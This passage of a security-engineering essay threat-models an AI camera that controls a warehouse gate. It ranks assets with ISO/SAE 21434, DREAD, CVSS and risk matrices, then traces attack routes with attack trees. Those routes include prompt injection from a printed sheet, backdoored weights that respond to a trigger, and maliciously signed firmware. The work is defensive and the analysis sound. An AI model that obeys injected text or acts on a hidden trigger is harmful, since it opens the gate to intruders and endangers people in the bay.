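Language models can also draft the list, but they tend to include too much. *LAsset* (2026), a tool for chip designers, removes any asset for which the model can't describe a plausible attack, and any that matches no entry in a public catalogue of weaknesses. The catalogue rule could remove new kinds of asset that need protection, since catalogues take time to cover them. Strict filters also removed valid assets in *SecID*. Across four test cases, a loose threshold kept 345 candidates and a moderate one kept 286, and both retained every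 asset on the reference list. The strictest threshold dropped 13 of those assets.

Ordinary companies take a less sophisticated approach to listing their assets. *Risk Management Practices in Information Security* (2020) surveyed organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and only 16 said they documented their assets. These organisations recorded hardware and applications more often than suppliers, and only 19% said their records were always up to date. Such a list would probably include a camera but not the company that signs its firmware.

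### Three published lists

Checklists were the most common way to identify risks in that survey, so gaps in published lists matter. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) sorts AI assets into five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. The camera's weights would fit under data, but no layer covers a gate.

The table compares three more documents. Microsoft's edge guidance has no formal asset inventory, so its column lists what the text describes as needing protection.

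| Asset | Microsoft, AI in general | Microsoft, edge AI | PSA Certified, smart cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and keys | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Network position | No | No | Bandwidth only |
| Authority over actuators | As agent actions and user safety | As authority over physical systems | Pan, tilt and zoom, as settings |
| Weights | No | Yes | If the AI runs in the protected part of the processor |
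| Update channel | No | Partly, through the origin of updates | Firmware and its certificate |
| Sensed data | As private data | As customer data | Yes |
| Correctness of outputs | Yes | No, it treats output as untrusted | No |
| Stored context | Instructions, prompts and contextual data | Tool descriptions, agent definitions and search indexes | Configuration only |
| Logs | No | No | Yes |
| The fleet | No | No | No |

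Some of these gaps reflect the document's purpose. PSA Certified had home and office cameras in mind, and it advises manufacturers to write a threat model for their own device. But a team that copied its list for the loading bay would have to add availability as well as the gate. For data assets, the profile lists integrity, authenticity or confidentiality as the properties to protect, but never availability, so an attack that only stopped the camera from working would threaten nothing on the list except perhaps the camera's computing power and bandwidth.

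A team may have good reasons to leave an asset out, but it should write them down. *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, makes this point about an earlier network-camera threat model that Arm commissioned. The model listed no threat to the privacy of the video. The review accepts that video privacy could be out of scope, but objects to leaving it out without saying so. If the camera's maker considers the warehouse network the operator's responsibility, the operator needs to know.

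## How are the assets ranked?

No vendor can protect every asset equally well, so the team has to decide which ones come first. Most scoring methods combine impact, which is how much harm follows if an attacker compromises the asset, with attack feasibility, which is how easy the attack is. Methods combine the two differently, so the same asset can rank at the bottom of the list under one method and at the top under another.

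### ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains and criticises this procedure. The team first writes damage scenarios, which describe harm to road users. At the loading bay, one scenario would be the gate closing on a driver. The team then rates each scenario's safety, financial, operational and privacy impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety.

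The team then rates how feasible each attack route is. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
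| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 makes feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several routes lead to the same harm, the team normally uses the easiest route's rating.

A matrix then turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example:

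| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a proficient thief (3 points) could take a camera down easily (1) and copy its weights within a week (1), using public knowledge and standard equipment (0 each). The total is 5, so feasibility is high. If losing the weights would do moderate harm, the risk value is 3.

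The annex's other two examples are quicker, but they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, which makes them unsuitable for a camera this easy to steal. One is based only on where the attacker has to be. The other uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou calculate that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 under it, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An open service port therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a thoroughly tested security chip.

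The points method has the opposite problem, because one attack can receive any of the four ratings. Breier and Hou show this with an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a chip while it checks its firmware. For the first person to develop the attack, the total is 27, or very low. Someone who follows the published method on their own unit needs about a week instead of months, and the total falls to 11, or high. It rises to 15 if they have the access of a repair workshop, and to 21 if they have to remove and refit the unit unnoticed. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 across these four cases, even though the chip is identical.

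Their remedy is to rate the attack for someone repeating it after the first attacker, and to assume the device doesn't resist it until there is evidence that it does. This seems right for a camera that may stay installed for a decade, since the first attacker will probably have published or sold the method by then.

### DREAD and CVSS

DREAD is simpler. Its five factors are damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The analyst rates each from 1 to 10 and adds up the ratings.

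An analyst might score a printed sheet that opens one gate at 5, 7, 9, 2 and 9, for a total of 32. Theft of the update-signing key might score 10, 10, 2, 10 and 2, for a total of 34. The totals are almost equal, although the warehouse might lose a pallet in the first attack and the second could give an attacker control of 10,000 cameras. Three of the five factors mostly concern how easy the attack is, so ease tends to outweigh harm. Discoverability also lowers the score of a flaw that the vendor believes nobody will find. Breier and Hou reject such reductions, and in their method analysts treat knowledge of the device as public unless evidence shows otherwise.

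The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3.1, whose base score comes from eight metrics. Four cover where an attacker can exploit the flaw from, how difficult that is, which privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something. A fifth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. The other three measure the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

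The CVSS base score is meant to be the same wherever the flaw occurs, so a bug in the camera's network software scores the same above a busy gate as above an empty car park. An asset without a known vulnerability has no score, however valuable it is. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says the score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Analysts can adjust the score for their own environment, but only 55% of those surveyed by Wunder and colleagues used the optional scores at work. The base score also has no metric for injury, which matters for a gate.

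A severity scheme can account for an asset's value. In Microsoft's severity table for AI systems, a flaw that lets someone extract a model's weights through its answers is Critical if the weights are confidential, but Low if they are public. Prompt injection that performs privileged actions without user involvement is also Critical. A team using this table could easily put both the weights and the gate in the top category, and would still have to decide which to protect first.

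### Should impact alone decide the order?

In its general AI guidance, Microsoft argues that a risk's impact should set its priority and that likelihood should only shape the response. Its main reason is that rare mistakes become frequent at scale. Suppose the camera's model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million decisions, and each camera makes 1,000 decisions a day. One camera would make the mistake about once in three years. The fleet makes 10 million decisions a day, so the operator should expect about ten such mistakes a day.

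The average is even less reassuring when there is an attacker, because someone who finds the one image in a million that fools the model can print it and use it every time. The cameras also share the same weights, so many may fail at once. For example, a new label design could confuse thousands of them on the same morning.

But the arithmetic is consistent with multiplying impact by likelihood, since ten mistakes a day multiplied by the harm from each gives a large expected loss. The error would be to use the rate for a single decision when the operator is responsible for the whole fleet. Microsoft's stronger point is that a low likelihood estimate creates "false comfort" and makes it easier for people to dismiss a severe risk. With a new kind of attack, the estimate may also be little more than a guess.

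Ranking by impact alone leaves some assets tied. If a team sorts 11 assets into four levels, at least one level will contain three or more, and the top levels are likely to be crowded. The ranking also leaves out the effort each fix takes. Closing the service port might take an engineer an afternoon, while rebuilding the system that signs firmware could take months. A team that followed impact strictly might leave the port open until the larger project was finished. Microsoft suggests human review for rare but severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones, which helps a team choose a control but not decide which of two severe risks to address first.

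Breier and Hou offer a way to break some of these ties without estimating likelihood. They judge hardware attacks by impact and by leverage, which is whether the result extends to other units or defeats a check that other protections rely on. For a major-impact attack that affects only one unit, a documented evaluation of the device's resistance is normally enough. If the attack has wider leverage, they require test results. A key shared by all 10,000 cameras could be as easy to read out as a key unique to one camera, but the shared key would need much stronger evidence of resistance.

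### Why multiplied scores can mislead

Impact and feasibility levels are ordinal, meaning they rank things but don't measure the distance between them. Severe is worse than major, but nobody has established that it is a third worse, as the labels 4 and 3 would imply. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication isn't defined on such a scale. People would hesitate to multiply "high" by "moderate", but the calculation looks reasonable once the levels are numbered.

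The resulting order can be wrong. In an invented example for the loading bay, a frequency of up to once a year scores 1, up to ten times a year scores 2, and anything more scores 3. A loss of up to £1,000 scores 1, up to £10,000 scores 2, and anything more scores 3.

| Event | Times a year | Loss each time | Score | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens for the wrong lorry | 9 | £9,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | £81,000 |
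| Gate refuses an expected lorry | 11 | £1,100 | 3 × 2 = 6 | £12,100 |

The refusals get the higher score, but the wrong openings cost almost seven times as much.

A matrix that avoids multiplication can make the same kind of mistake. Krisper retells an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, but a US military matrix would rate it medium and the second high.

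Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. They can be "worse than useless" when more harmful events tend to be rarer. This is a concern for the camera because the signing key would cause the most harm if stolen but ought to be the hardest to steal, while a printed sheet is easy to make and usually opens only one gate.

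Some matrices are also coloured inconsistently. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, summarises a review in which most of the papers examined had matrices with some red cells that were less risky than some yellow ones.

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to prompt discussion, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and to keep a workshop on track. These are fair reasons to use a matrix in a meeting, but they do little to justify using it to allocate the budget.

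Krisper proposes abandoning matrices and estimating real quantities instead. The team gives each quantity a plausible range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations of values from the ranges. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any particular amount. The team compares this curve with the losses it is prepared to accept.

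Ranges can be informative even without a simulation. Suppose a leak of footage happens once every 2 to 20 years and costs £5,000 to £100,000, while misuse of the signing key happens once every 50 to 500 years and costs £5 million to £50 million. The average yearly loss is then between £250 and £50,000 for the footage, and between £10,000 and £1 million for the key. The key is probably the greater risk, but the ranges overlap. All these figures are guesses, and a real team might not have much better ones, but a range at least shows the uncertainty that a score of 2 hides. Krisper accepts that a quantitative model can also leave out an important factor.

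In pairwise comparison, the team considers two assets at a time and decides which loss would be worse, without assigning numbers. Five assets need ten comparisons, but 11 need 55. If the team ranks the gate above the key, the key above the weights and the weights above the gate, it knows that its judgements conflict. The method produces an order but doesn't measure how much worse one loss would be than another, so it can't show whether a control is worth its price.

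Breier and Hou compare attack routes more strictly. One route dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. If an open service port exposes a key, for instance, the port has to be closed before it is worth paying a laboratory to test whether someone could recover the same key by measuring the chip's power use. This comparison is valid on an ordinal scale because it doesn't add or multiply scores, but it can't rank two routes when each is harder than the other on a different factor.

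Wolters Kluwer argues that the time teams spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls work.

### Five assets, three rules

The following scores for the loading-bay camera are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. Impact runs from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe). The standard's scale stops at severe, so the fleet scores add a 5 for severe harm at many sites at once. The first table counts only the direct harm from losing each asset. An arrow marks a score that changes from one camera to the fleet.

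| Asset | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update-signing key | 1 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 1 |
| Device credential | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gate authority | 4 | 3 → 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Weights | 1 | 2 → 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Footage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The direct harm from losing the signing key is the work of replacing it, which is far greater for 10,000 cameras than for one. Wrong gate openings do more harm across the fleet because thieves could repeat a successful trick at other bays. The weights are also worth more to a vendor that sells thousands of cameras running them.

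Feasibility uses the five factors from ISO/SAE 21434 and stays the same for one camera and the fleet.

| Assumed attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key: defeat two-person approval at the supplier | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Very low (1) |
| Credential: extract it from a stolen camera's security chip | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium (3) |
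| Gate: open it with a printed sheet | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High (4) |
| Gate: close it on someone by taking over the camera | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low (2) |
| Weights: copy them through the service port | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High (4) |
| Footage: obtain recordings over the warehouse network | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium (3) |

The gate needs two rows because its easiest attack doesn't cause its worst outcome. Getting the gate opened with a printed sheet is easy and causes major harm at one site, so it scores 3 × 4 = 12. Closing the gate on someone causes severe harm but is harder to do, so it scores 4 × 2 = 8. Multiplying the severe impact by the high feasibility would give 16, but no attack in the table has both. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this mistake by giving each damage scenario its own risk value, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains.

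The third rule uses the dependency graph to find the worst harm an attacker could reach through the asset, allowing for any weakening of the attacker's control along the way. The day's delivery list limits what altered weights can do at one camera, so their harm is rated major rather than severe. The credential leads to the warehouse network, where the harm is also assumed to be major.

| Asset | Highest impact: one camera | Fleet | Impact × feasibility: one camera | Fleet | Including reachable harm: one camera | Fleet |
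|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update-signing key | 2 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Device credential | 2 | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Gate authority | 4 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Footage | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 | 3 |

For one camera, ranking the assets by their highest single impact puts the gate first and the footage second, with the other three tied. Multiplying impact by feasibility separates those three and puts the signing key last. When the ranking counts harm reachable through an asset, the key ties with the gate for first, because malicious firmware signed with it could drive the gate motor.

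For the fleet, the key ranks first alone under the third rule and still ranks last under the second. The weights overtake the footage when the team multiplies, because the vendor has more to lose. They also rise to joint second under the third rule, since a trick rehearsed on a stolen copy could work at many bays. The credential stays where it was because each camera is assumed to have its own. If the cameras shared one credential, a single theft would expose every account, and the credential's fleet score under the third rule would have to rise.

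The signing key can rank low even when the assessment includes the harm that its compromise could lead to. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a team would count the injury that malicious firmware could cause and rate the impact as severe. With very low feasibility, the example matrix gives a risk value of 2. Severe is the top of the impact scale, so the value would be 2 whether the attack affected one camera or 10,000.

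That value also depends on how the supplier organises its staff. If one employee can sign firmware alone, the attack might take a day (0) and require proficient skills (3), confidential knowledge (7), a moderate window (4) and standard equipment (0). The total drops from 40 to 14, feasibility becomes medium, and the risk value rises from 2 to 4, although the camera is unchanged.

Part of the ranking depends only on the numbers used to label the levels. For one camera, the footage scores 9 and the weights score 8. If the team labelled high feasibility 5 instead of 4, which would be just as legitimate, the weights would score 10 and rank above the footage, which would still score 9.

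The third rule is the best starting point for this camera because the signing key matters mainly for what it gives an attacker access to. The team can then use feasibility and cost to break ties and decide the order of the work. It might close the service port this week because that is cheaper, even though the signing key ranks higher, as long as it doesn't use this as an excuse to postpone work on the key.

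### How far do analysts agree?

Different people often score the same vulnerability differently. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 196 CVSS users each scored four vulnerabilities. On the scope metric, about 60% chose one value and 40% the other for every vulnerability examined. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Years of CVSS experience made no difference to how often participants matched the official guidance. About 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. The participants were volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users.

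Wunder and colleagues cite a study by Holm and Afridi, which found that 38% of evaluations differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), where eight people scored threats to a payment system for AI agents. They used CVSS 4.0 with ten added factors, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band about 92% of the time. Each person first completed two practice examples and was told which system design to assume, which may explain part of the difference. But the figure isn't corrected for chance, and because there are only a few broad bands, raters can choose the same band even when their underlying scores differ.

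In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating on 60% of 30 items and were within one level of each other on 96.7%. The paper argues that such small differences are unlikely to dominate the final results. In the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix, however, a one-level difference is often enough to change the risk value. When impact is major, for example, each step up in feasibility raises the risk value by one.

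There is less evidence about ISO/SAE 21434 itself. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) draws on a car supplier's first months with the standard. According to Breier and Hou, the paper found that the points method gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. The paper reports practical experience rather than a measured comparison, and Breier and Hou haven't measured agreement under their own rules either. Changing the method can also change the result. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) used a public catalogue of attack patterns to score a Bluetooth spoofing attack and got a risk value of 3, where the standard's example gave 4.

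Combining several experts' rankings can help. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked the same attack vectors. Their rankings varied, as did the level of agreement within the seven groups they formed, but combining the rankings gave a more consistent answer. A consistent answer can still be wrong if the experts share a blind spot. None of these studies tested whether different analysts rank a physical device's assets in the same order.

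A team can at least find out which disagreements matter by having two people score the camera separately. If the second analyst rated the window for obtaining the footage as easy instead of moderate, the total would fall from 14 to 11 and feasibility would become high. The footage would then score 12 for one camera, the same as the gate.

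## How is an attack traced from perception to action?

Once the team has ranked the camera's assets, it must work out how an attacker could reach each one. An attack on the gate may begin with a sheet of paper, a stolen credential or a file on a server, and it passes through several parts of the system before the gate moves. Tracing the attack means listing these steps in order and noting what each depends on.

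### The loop as a chain

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write one turn of the perception-and-action loop as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here t is the turn number of the loop, and each letter stands for a representation, the form information takes at that stage. The next observation, oₜ₊₁, shows the changed surroundings and begins the next turn.

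| Symbol | Representation | At the loading bay | Who could change it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Task | The operator's instructions | Someone with the operator's login |
| mₜ | Context | Tool descriptions and the day's delivery list | Someone who can edit the list |
| oₜ | Observation | A camera frame | A passer-by |
| sₜ | World state | "Lorry waiting, pallet 4471" | An intruder in the camera's software |
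| hₜ | Reasoning | The model's internal calculations | Someone who altered the weights |
| pₜ | Plan | Look up pallet 4471, then request the gate | An intruder in the model's process |
| aₜ | Action | An "open gate" request for pallet 4471 | Another program on the camera |
| rₜ₊₁ | Execution | The motor running | Someone who controls the firmware |
| xₜ₊₁ | Surroundings | The gate open, the lorry moving in | Anyone in the bay |

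Liu and colleagues place a trust boundary wherever a representation passes to a part of the system with more power to decide or act. At the loading bay this happens at nearly every arrow. When the model reads "pallet 4471" in a frame, the system starts treating print that anyone could have produced as a fact about a delivery. When the plan is turned into a request, its text becomes a command that can move a gate. Unless something checks the information at these points, an error introduced early can reach the motor without the attacker touching any of the later steps.

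Feedback lets a robot correct its own drift, but it can also make errors grow, since each movement changes what the robot sees next. A simplified model shows how much depends on the correction. Suppose a misleading patch adds 1 mm of error to a robot arm's position at every decision, and each turn of the loop multiplies the existing error by g:

eₜ₊₁ = g × eₜ + 1 mm

If g is 0.5, the robot removes half of its error with each decision, and the total never exceeds 2 mm. If g is 1, the 1 mm errors add up, so 19 decisions (about a second for the policy π0) produce 19 mm of error. If g is 1.1, 19 decisions produce about 51 mm. The attacker's patch is identical in all three cases, which is why Liu and colleagues consider the size of the disturbance in the image a poor measure of the danger.

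Feng and colleagues add that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before the system corrects it. A loaded forklift, for instance, keeps rolling after its software has detected the mistake. Errors are much less likely to build up in the loading-bay camera, because misreading one label doesn't affect how it reads the next.

### Entry, mechanism, path and effect

Liu and colleagues describe an attack with four items, written ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩. B₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker compromises. M is the mechanism, or technical method. P is the path through later boundaries, and E is the final effect.

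The entry point needs its own item because the same mechanism can enter in several places. Prompt injection can arrive on a printed sheet, in a retrieved document or in a message from another robot, so the team won't know where to look if its threat list includes only "prompt injection". Listing the effect doesn't identify the entry point either, because many different attacks end with the gate opening for the wrong person.

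The analyst finds the entry by looking for the earliest point where the attacker acts directly on a representation and makes it untrustworthy. Liu and colleagues turn this into 12 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" identifies the entry. The list begins with whether someone introduced the malicious influence during the model's training or distribution. It then covers the user's instructions, stored context, things in the scene that the sensor reads correctly, and raw sensor signals. The later questions cover world state, reasoning, plans and actions, then the network, other robots and the actuators.

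Three pieces of paper at the loading bay show how the questions work:

- A sheet with a written order enters through the scene. The camera reads the words correctly, and the failure is that the model treats them as having authority.
- A sticker with a pattern that makes the model misread a 3 as an 8 enters through perception, because the observation itself is misleading.
- A forged label with the number of a pallet that really is due also enters through the scene, since the camera reads it correctly.

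Liu and colleagues explain attacks through the scene as text gaining authority it shouldn't have. This explanation fits the forged label badly, because a pallet label is supposed to identify the arriving pallet. Restricting what text in view may change would stop the written order but not the forged label. To stop the forged label, the warehouse would need some way to authenticate the delivery itself.

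The order of the questions can also mislead the team. Suppose a thief uses a stolen credential to add a false delivery to the day's list. The model receives the false delivery through a lookup, and lookup results count as stored context, which the third question covers. But the attacker first crossed a boundary at the cloud service, which the tenth question covers. The definition of an entry should take precedence over the order here, or the team will inspect the camera's copy of the list when the weakness is in the cloud.

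### Five layers and twelve surfaces

Liu and colleagues call each possible entry point an attack surface and group the 12 surfaces into five layers. They also count how many published attacks and defences involve each surface. The examples in this table are for the loading-bay camera.

| Layer | Surface | Example | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and supply chain | Altered model file | 16 | 12 |
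| External information | User instructions | False order through the operator's login | 15 | 8 |
| External information | Context and memory | Altered tool description | 2 | 2 |
| External information | Physical scene | Written order on a sheet | 10 | 5 |
| External information | Perception and sensors | Pattern that causes a misreading | 29 | 20 |
| External information | World state | False report that the gate is shut | 4 | 8 |
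| Cognition and decision | Reasoning and internal representations | Manipulation of the model's attention | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Plans and goals | Gate request without a lookup | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Actions, code and tools | Changed pallet number in a gate request | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and external services | Stolen credential | 6 | 2 |
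| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between robots | False message from another camera | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Execution control and availability | Direct command to the motor | 5 | 18 |

The survey contains 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to 15 August 2026. Of the attack records, 30 date from 2026. The columns add up to more than the totals because each record counts under between two and three surfaces on average.

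Perception and the action interface each appear in half of the attack records. These counts show which surfaces the attacks involve but not where the attacks begin, which the survey argues matters most. In the survey's full list, all 29 records for the action interface also include at least one other surface, such as user instructions or perception, and the list has no separate column for the entry point.

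Defences cluster near the end of the chain. About three-quarters of them cover the action interface, and execution control has 18 defence records and five attack records. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for a final barrier in front of a model that nobody fully trusts. Such a barrier can detect a dangerous movement but may accept a safe-looking one that rests on a forged fact, such as opening the gate for a pallet that appears to be on the list.

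Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure research attention, not the likelihood of attack. Perception and action attract many papers partly because benchmarks for them are easy to build. The count for networks is low partly because the survey deliberately excludes most conventional robot security. It would be a serious mistake for a designer to conclude from the six attack records that attackers rarely use networks.

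A survey's scope can greatly change its counts. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no on-device defences against adversarial inputs, while this survey has 20 defence records for perception. Neither count measures how well a wall-mounted camera would resist an adversarial sticker. Liu and colleagues covered robots and included newer work, and they note that researchers still test much of it mainly in simulation.

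### Finding the routes

The 12 surfaces help to classify an attack that someone has already thought of. Schneider offers a workflow for thinking of attacks in the first place, based on five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. It has eight steps:

1. Map the system onto the five zones.
2. List the entry points in each zone.
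3. Walk through realistic attacks from zone to zone.
4. Build attack trees for the most serious ones.
5. Tag each node of a tree with a risk from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.
6. Use the tags to look up candidate controls in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.
7. Ask what would happen if each control failed or an attacker bypassed it.
8. Check whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

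Schneider recommends writing each attacker's goal as a user story, the format software teams use for features. A story for the camera might be "As a driver with no delivery, I want the gate to open, so that I can take a pallet." This identifies the attacker, the goal and the harm. If a team can't name an attacker, it probably has a vague worry instead of a threat.

At the loading bay, the result of the last step depends on how far the attack has got. The camera as a whole has private footage, a view that strangers control and a connection to the cloud. But the model can only look up deliveries and ask for the gate to open, so a written order can't make it send the footage anywhere. An attacker who took over the model's process could escape that limit.

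Schneider's advice on physical access makes sense for an office assistant, but not for a camera that is easy to reach. He suggests that an attack requiring physical access to a data centre is less urgent than one that works by email.

Exein adapts the zones to physical devices and calls them perception, reasoning, action, memory and state, and connectivity. The main change is to connectivity, which covers the cloud, the fleet and the update channel as well as other agents. For each ranked asset, the team asks how an attacker could reach it from each stage. Exein says an afternoon is enough. The camera has 11 assets and five stages, which makes 55 questions. A four-hour session allows about four minutes for each, enough for a first pass but not for checking the answers.

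Exein's article recommends scanning the AI software before shipping and enforcing limits in the operating system's kernel, and it names an Exein product for each. The recommendations may still be right, but the article reports no tests of them and leaves those to later case studies. Its five stages also don't obviously cover a thief who opens the camera on a bench, so the team would have to add that attacker separately.

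*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, describes a related scheme based on a military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The attacker corrupts what an agent reads, then corrupts its reasoning, then spreads to other agents and finally causes irreversible harm. The scheme is meant for agents that remember earlier sessions and carry out plans across them, so much of it doesn't apply to this camera. Piccardo and colleagues validate it on a constructed case of financial fraud, which shows that the phases can describe an attack but not that they help a team find one.

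### Five routes at the loading bay

The following routes use the four items from Liu and colleagues.

| Route | Entry | Mechanism | Path | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | A sheet in the camera's view | Prompt injection | Frame → model → gate request → decision code → motor | The gate opens for a stranger |
| Stolen credential | The cloud service | Impersonating a camera | False delivery on the list → camera's copy → decision code → motor | The gate opens for a lorry that nobody ordered |
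| Altered model file | The model-update channel | Weights that respond to a trigger | Stored weights → model → gate request → decision code → motor | The gate opens when the trigger appears |
| Malicious firmware | The firmware-update channel | Firmware with a valid signature that the attacker obtained | Updater → boot chain → gate driver → motor | The gate moves whenever the attacker chooses |
| Runtime flaw | The runtime's network interface | Malformed data that gives control of the process | Runtime process → camera's network access → other machines | The attacker reaches machines that trust the camera |

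The printed-text route, which researchers have tried on real robots, depends here on whether the lookup tool can list the day's deliveries, because the decision code only accepts a pallet number on that list. If it can, a written order could make the model find a valid number and request the gate. If the tool only confirms a number the model already has, the attacker has to supply a valid one. Anyone who knows a valid number could simply forge the label, so prompt injection would gain them very little.

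The earlier dependency graph had no arrow from the camera's credential to the gate. Tracing the stolen-credential route shows that this omission assumes the cloud service won't let a camera's account change anything that affects the gate. The assumption holds if the account can only read the delivery list. If the account can also edit the list, the graph needs that arrow, because an attacker could use the credential to affect the gate while every part of the camera works correctly.

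An attacker may alter a model file months before the change has any effect. Liu and colleagues classify these as supply-chain attacks even if the trigger appears in the camera's view. An investigator who examined only the frame from when the gate opened might blame the camera's perception and never check where the weights came from.

Malicious firmware bypasses both the model and the decision code, and is the only one of these routes that leads directly to closing the gate on someone. Tracing the chain of representations doesn't reveal it, because nothing unusual happens until the motor runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in perception, planning and control pipelines, which describe how a task flows but omit the cloud and the data lifecycle. Firmware also has no clear place in the 12 questions, because it could count as the distribution of a component or as part of a software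 chain.

In the last route, the model's outputs may all be correct and the gate may never move. The attacker already controls an office PC in the warehouse, so taking over the camera only helps if the camera can reach something that the PC can't. A team therefore has to know which machines accept connections from the camera before it can judge how serious the flaw is.

### Attack trees and cut sets

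An attack tree shows which steps are alternatives and which an attacker has to combine, which a table of routes doesn't. The goal is at the top, and the steps an attacker can take are at the bottom. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of opening a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or tampering with its installation. Overhearing the combination is an AND node because the attacker has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

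*Foundations of Attack Trees* traces attack trees, which are usually credited to Schneier, to the older fault trees that engineers use to study breakdowns.

The tree below is for one goal at the loading bay. It includes the forged label, and it assumes the lookup tool can list the day's deliveries. The numbers are invented estimates of the attacker's working days.

- Goal: the gate opens for someone with no delivery (OR)
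  - The camera accepts a forged label (AND)
    - Learn a pallet number due that day: 5
    - Print a matching label: 1
  - The model obeys a printed sheet: 3
  - An altered model responds to a trigger (AND)
    - Install the altered model file: 20
    - Show the trigger: 1
  - The camera accepts a false delivery (AND)
    - Obtain a camera's credential: 30
    - Add a delivery to the list: 1
    - Print a matching label: 1
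  - Malicious firmware opens the gate (AND)
    - Get the firmware signed: 180
    - Deliver it through the update channel: 5
  - An intruder in the runtime's process requests the gate: 25

The runtime flaw appears here, even though its route led to the warehouse network, because an attacker who controls the runtime's process can also send gate requests that appear to come from the model. This was easy to miss when tracing a single route. Schneier gives each goal its own tree and lets trees share branches, so the same step would also appear in a tree for the network.

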